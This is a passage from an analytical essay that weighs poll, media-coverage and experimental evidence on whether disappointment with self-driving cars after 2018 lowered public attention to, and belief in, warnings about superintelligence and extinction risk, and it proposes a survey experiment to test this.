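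Only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The same article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read the 2060 forecast worried more about losing jobs within the next ten years than those who read the 2026 one, which makes little sense as a reaction to the dates themselves.

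Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have been more believable than the 2026 one, which was less than two years away. They did not measure believability, so this is a guess. If it is right, vivid claims that superintelligence is imminent could be less persuasive than cautious warnings like the one from the four scientists in 2014.

The experiment weakens the assumption behind the third link but does not refute it. Reading a nearer date hardly changed participants' own estimates of when AI would take jobs. The experiment therefore shows that telling people a nearer date does little to alarm them, but it can't show what would happen if they came to expect AI sooner, because few of them did. Years of news about self-driving cars might change expectations more than one short article did.

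Job loss is also a different kind of danger from human extinction. People know what unemployment is like and may have settled views about it. Superintelligence was less familiar, so a change in what people thought AI could do might have had more effect on whether they believed the warnings. It might also have had less effect, if most people dismissed extinction as science fiction whatever date was forecast.

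### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these researchers presented people with a self-driving car's failure and then measured their belief in the risk from superintelligence. They also didn't test the effect of a missed deadline, though missed deadlines contributed at least as much to the disappointment as the Uber crash did. A missed deadline may make people doubt the company's promises, but it doesn't show them a machine making a mistake.

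A direct test could randomly assign a representative sample of adults to read one of five news articles of similar length.

| Article | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian after its software misjudges her path | Shows the effect of a dangerous AI failure |
| A human driver kills a pedestrian in similar circumstances | Shows the effect of reading about any fatal crash |
| A company misses its robotaxi deadline, but nobody is hurt | Shows the effect of disappointment without danger |
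| A robotaxi service opens on time and works well | Shows what might have happened if the promises had come true |
| An article about something unrelated | Provides a baseline |

To test the first link, participants would estimate when cars will be able to drive themselves everywhere. To test the second, they would estimate what AI will be able to do in unrelated fields, such as medicine or scientific research, and when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Finally, they would all read the same short warning about superintelligence, rate how believable it was and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The researchers could also let participants donate part of their payment to a charity that works on the problem, since people can say they are very worried without giving anything up.

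A study would need to ask separately how capable and how dangerous people think AI is. If the causal story is right, the crash and the missed deadline would each make people think AI is less capable and find the warning less believable. But if the crash made AI seem less capable and more dangerous, belief in the warning might not fall.

Even if expectations and belief in the warning fell together, the first change might not have caused the second. To test this, the researchers would also need to change expectations by some other means. They could show a random half of the baseline group good evidence of recent AI progress, then check that these people moved their expected dates earlier. Without that check, they would run into the same problem as Menon and Zhang.

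The sample would have to be large. As a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/d² people in each group. Longoni and colleagues found an effect of 0.35 standard deviations between two similar algorithms, which would take about 130 people per group to detect. The effect of a car crash on beliefs about superintelligence would probably be much smaller. If it were 0.1 standard deviations, each group would need about 1,600 people, or about 8,000 across the five groups.

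The researchers should question the same people again a month later, because several measures of trust in self-driving cars recovered within about a month of the Uber crash. They would also have to allow for changes since 2018. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day has plenty of other evidence about AI, so one article about a car may hardly affect their views. Comparing them with people who have little experience of AI would give a better idea of how the public might have reacted in 2018, although people who still avoid AI may be unusual in other ways.

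## Did the disappointment cause attention to superintelligence warnings to fall?

The fourth link holds only if attention to superintelligence warnings fell after March 2018, or at least rose less than it would have if the cars had arrived on time. News databases are the best record of attention in those years. The result depends on whether one counts the articles about danger or calculates their share of all articles about AI.

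### Attention before and after the crash

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then searched these for four common ways of presenting AI, including one called "Killer Robots", which covered articles with terms such as "autonomous weapons", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk". The "Killer Robots" share of AI articles peaked in 2015, rose slightly in 2017 and was down to 0.2% in 2020. The decline began about three years before the Uber crash, so the crash cannot have started it.

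Most of the search terms concern weapons, so the results are only a rough guide to attention to superintelligence warnings. Imbrie and colleagues connect the 2015 peak with a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and the 2017 rise with a short film about them. But the articles mentioned Elon Musk more than anyone else, so they probably overlapped with coverage of superintelligence warnings.

There were 96 of these articles in 2020, compared with an average of 48 a year from 2012 to 2019. Their share of AI news fell because AI news as a whole grew much faster. The published percentages imply that roughly 45% of all AI articles from those nine years appeared in 2020, and many AI articles were plain financial reporting.

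Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched English-language news and found more than 2,000 articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Nerlich noted a clear increase from about 2017 and reported no fall after 2018. These are raw counts, and an article about pandemics or climate change could be counted for a single mention of AI. But the British articles Nerlich read more closely include coverage of Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which rated AI with the wrong goals as a greater existential risk than climate change, so newspapers were still covering such warnings after 2018.

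There was not much attention to lose in the first place. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a search of three leading American newspapers for articles containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". AI was almost absent from these articles through 2015. In a 2015 poll by Monmouth University, 30% of Americans had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". Worldwide, people searched Google for AI about as often as for dinosaurs during most of the decade before ChatGPT, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*

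*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) shows that ordinary risks from AI took up a small share of Wall Street Journal articles before 2016 and have been a persistent topic since.

The crash and the missed deadlines could still have prolonged the decline in the share of articles about danger. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles presenting AI as an economic gold rush reached their highest share in 2018, which fits this idea because enthusiasm may have cooled after that. But articles about AI replacing human workers had been losing share since 2015, as had articles about killer robots.

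Stephen Hawking, one of the best-known people warning about AI, died on 14 March 2018, four days before the crash. His death makes any comparison before and after the crash harder to interpret, because any drop in headlines about superintelligence could simply reflect the loss of a scientist whom newspapers often quoted.

### Who used the cars to dismiss the danger?

The disappointment could have reduced attention to superintelligence warnings only if people connected the two, and some did. Rodney Brooks argued in 2019 that the delays in self-driving cars showed AGI was distant and therefore not an urgent threat. In 2020 Oren Etzioni listed self-driving cars among the milestones that AI would have to pass before anyone needed to worry. Both were AI researchers writing mainly for people interested in technology. Tim Cross made a similar argument to The Economist's general readers in 2020,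 but cars were only one of several disappointments he listed. The BBC reported that year that interest in superintelligence was fading, but it did not attribute this to cars.

None of these people was a government official. But so few examples cannot show how common the argument was. Finding out would require collecting articles and parliamentary speeches from 2018 to 2022 that dismissed the danger of AI, then counting how many gave self-driving cars as a reason.

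Sceptics were dismissing the danger of superintelligence well before self-driving cars disappointed anyone. In January 2015, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* accused journalists of lying and described AI researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as a tiny minority. Monmouth University published its poll that year with a comment from the computer scientist Richard Scherl, who saw "a huge gap" between what machines could do and human-level intelligence. The delays to self-driving cars gave people who already held this view a good new example, which is a smaller effect than changing people's minds.

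### Other explanations for low attention

At least four other explanations could account for superintelligence staying out of the news between 2018 and 2022, and each predicts something that disappointment with cars does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Other harms from AI took the headlines | Coverage of AI's risks keeps growing but moves to subjects such as privacy and bias |
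| The pandemic displaced other dangers | Attention drops suddenly in early 2020, and drops for unrelated dangers such as nuclear war too |
| Few people had used a general-purpose AI | Attention stays low however the cars perform, then jumps when people can try such a system |
| News about AI became mostly business news | The share of AI articles about danger falls, but their number does not |

The business explanation fits the findings in *Contending Frames* well, because the share of articles about danger fell even though there were more of them in 2020 than in an average earlier year. It also explains why the share started falling in 2015, when carmakers were still making their boldest promises.

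There is some evidence that other AI harms received more news coverage than superintelligence. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an analysis of 3,661 news articles about AI ethics from roughly the year before. Data privacy accounted for 14% of them, facial recognition for 13% and biased algorithms for 11%, while robots and driverless cars together made up 9%. Superintelligence was not among the seven topics in the analysis. But the analysts built their search from a list of ethical principles for AI, so they may have missed articles about extinction.

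Researchers disagree about whether coverage of AI was becoming more critical. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites one study that found an increasingly critical tone in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and others that found mostly positive coverage over several decades. A more critical tone would not show whether attention to superintelligence warnings fell, because disappointment with AI might also lead journalists to criticise it more.

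It is also uncertain whether one worry about AI displaces another. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who read warnings that AI could cause human extinction stayed just as aware of AI's present harms, according to the University of Zurich. But newspapers have limited space, so editors may have to choose between the two subjects even if readers can worry about both.

The pandemic changed what people read about. The three newspapers in the apocalypse study published almost three times as many articles linking disease with the apocalypse from 2020 to 2023 as in all of the 2010s. The pandemic could explain a drop in attention to AI in 2020, but not a decline that began in 2015.

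The explanation that few people had used a general-purpose AI predicts what happened next better than the others. Interest in AI was flat for years and then jumped in 2022, when the public could first try programs that produced pictures and text on request. Because the jump came at a terrible time for self-driving cars, it is a useful test of these explanations.

### Cars and AI in 2022 and 2023

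Argo AI, one of the best-funded self-driving companies, closed in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Early in 2023, the AAA recorded a sharp rise in fear of riding in self-driving cars. If people judged warnings about AI by the progress of self-driving cars, warnings issued in this period should have received little attention.

The warnings reached more people than ever in 2023. In March, more than a thousand researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about existential risk from AI. At the end of that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

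News about AI increased tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). The share of AI articles that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles must have grown roughly twelvefold. Most of that language was about risk or harm in general. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) shows that existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles about AI's harms and 9.0% of the European ones, while about half in each region dealt with harms to society. Superintelligence warnings therefore received a small share of coverage even when they were most prominent, so a small share in 2019 does not mean that journalists had stopped believing them.

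Public concern also rose. In January 2023, before the open letter and Hinton's resignation, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question from April 2015 about how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried had risen from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. The margin of error on the 11-point change is about 6.5 points, so some increase is very likely real.

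Monmouth did not ask the question between 2015 and 2023, so worry could have fallen to 35% in 2019 and then recovered, or it could have risen throughout. Such gaps are common. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on public opinion and concluded that the field lacks high-quality studies that follow attitudes over time.

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is more useful here because it polled people in late 2021, after most of the robotaxi deadlines had passed but before ChatGPT existed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 in April and May 2023.

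| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to ..." | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |

All three increases are statistically significant, but the 2021 figures matter more for the fourth link. At the end of the worst years for self-driving cars, more than two-thirds of Americans already thought AI might harm future generations, so the disappointment had evidently not persuaded most people that AI was too weak to be dangerous. However, the question doesn't specify the kind of harm, so someone worried only about unemployment could agree with every statement.

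The wording of polls specifically about extinction or a threat to humanity varied so much that their results are hard to combine into a trend. AI Impacts lists most of the polls in the next table. The two 2023 AIMS survey questions come from a separate round of interviews.

| Date | Pollster | Statement or question | Share agreeing or concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
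| 2017 | Morning Consult | AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% |
| 2018 | Brookings | AI is a threat to humans | 32% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | 61% |
| May to July 2023 | AIMS | AI will cause the end of the human race | 52% |
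| May to July 2023 | AIMS | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |

The drop in the share of people who saw a threat, from 50% in 2017 to 32% in 2018, may not support the causal explanation, because 44% of people in the 2018 Brookings poll took neither side, compared with 19% in the 2017 Morning Consult poll. Among those who did take a side, the share who saw a threat was 62% in 2017 and 57% in 2018. The polls' different wording could easily account for that five-point gap.

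Many people were concerned about AI in 2023, but often not strongly. In an April YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, only 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. In a smaller follow-up, more people were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. The research group Rethink Priorities asked people in April and June how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32%, even though the Center for AI Safety's statement had come out in between. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly argues that there is little strong evidence that the extinction warnings mobilised the public. ChatGPT itself may have worried people more than the warnings did.

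### Did ChatGPT simply outweigh the cars?

A defender of the causal explanation could accept all this and reply that ChatGPT, a vivid new product, outweighed the older disappointment with self-driving cars. Suppose ChatGPT added 15 points to the share of people worried about extinction, and lingering disappointment with cars subtracted four. Worry would rise by 11 points, just as it would if ChatGPT had added 11 and the cars had made no difference. The 2023 polls cannot be used to distinguish these cases or to rule out that the cars kept worry down from 2018 to 2021.

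There is a limit to how large or lasting any effect of the disappointment could have been, because a chatbot unrelated to self-driving cars was enough to overcome it within months. The Cruise accident in October 2023 came too late to affect these polls, but companies had already been missing robotaxi deadlines for years.

ChatGPT may not have caused the increase in worry, either. In Monmouth's January poll, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried about its threat to human existence as those who had heard little or nothing. Adults under 35 had heard the most but were the least worried, at 46%, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. If ChatGPT had frightened people, those who had heard the most about AI should have been more worried, unless people who follow AI news also tend to like AI. Part of the increase may therefore have happened before ChatGPT,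 during the years when disappointment with self-driving cars was supposed to be making people complacent.

Monmouth's data could provide a rough test of the reply. The pollsters asked the same 805 people whether self-driving delivery trucks were a good idea, and 62% said they were a bad idea. If failures on the road still made AI seem harmless, those people should have been less worried about extinction than the other respondents. People who dislike self-driving trucks because they are wary of all AI would push the result the other way.

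If ChatGPT did cause the rise, that would support the third link, that people find the warnings more believable when they expect more of AI. American adults became more confident in AI's capabilities between 2021 and 2023, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), and their concern rose over the same period. In the experiment that gave people different dates for powerful AI, reading a nearer date did little to alarm them. Using a capable system, or hearing friends talk about one, may be more persuasive than reading a forecast. But this would be evidence of what happens when expectations rise. Disappointment with self-driving cars could have had the reverse effect only if it lowered expectations of AI in general, and the polls from 2018 to 2022 show little sign of that.

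### Expectations in 2026

In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and only 8% said not as fast, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollster Public First had asked a similar question three years earlier and got 42%, 35% and 6%. But these results do not show that expectations were high before ChatGPT, because people who had come to expect very little by 2020 would be easy to surprise.

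Americans remained wary of self-driving cars. A month before the Quinnipiac poll, most told Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Evidently people can distrust the cars and still think that AI as a whole is advancing quickly.

Americans have also become more negative about AI. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 18% expected a positive one. Neither pollster asked about extinction, and much of the concern is about jobs, privacy and data centres.

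The Quinnipiac poll also implies that more than half of Americans consider AI unreliable and are still concerned about it. Seventy-six per cent said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so at least 56% must have given both answers (76 + 80 − 100). This is some evidence against the assumption that people stop fearing a technology once they see it make mistakes.
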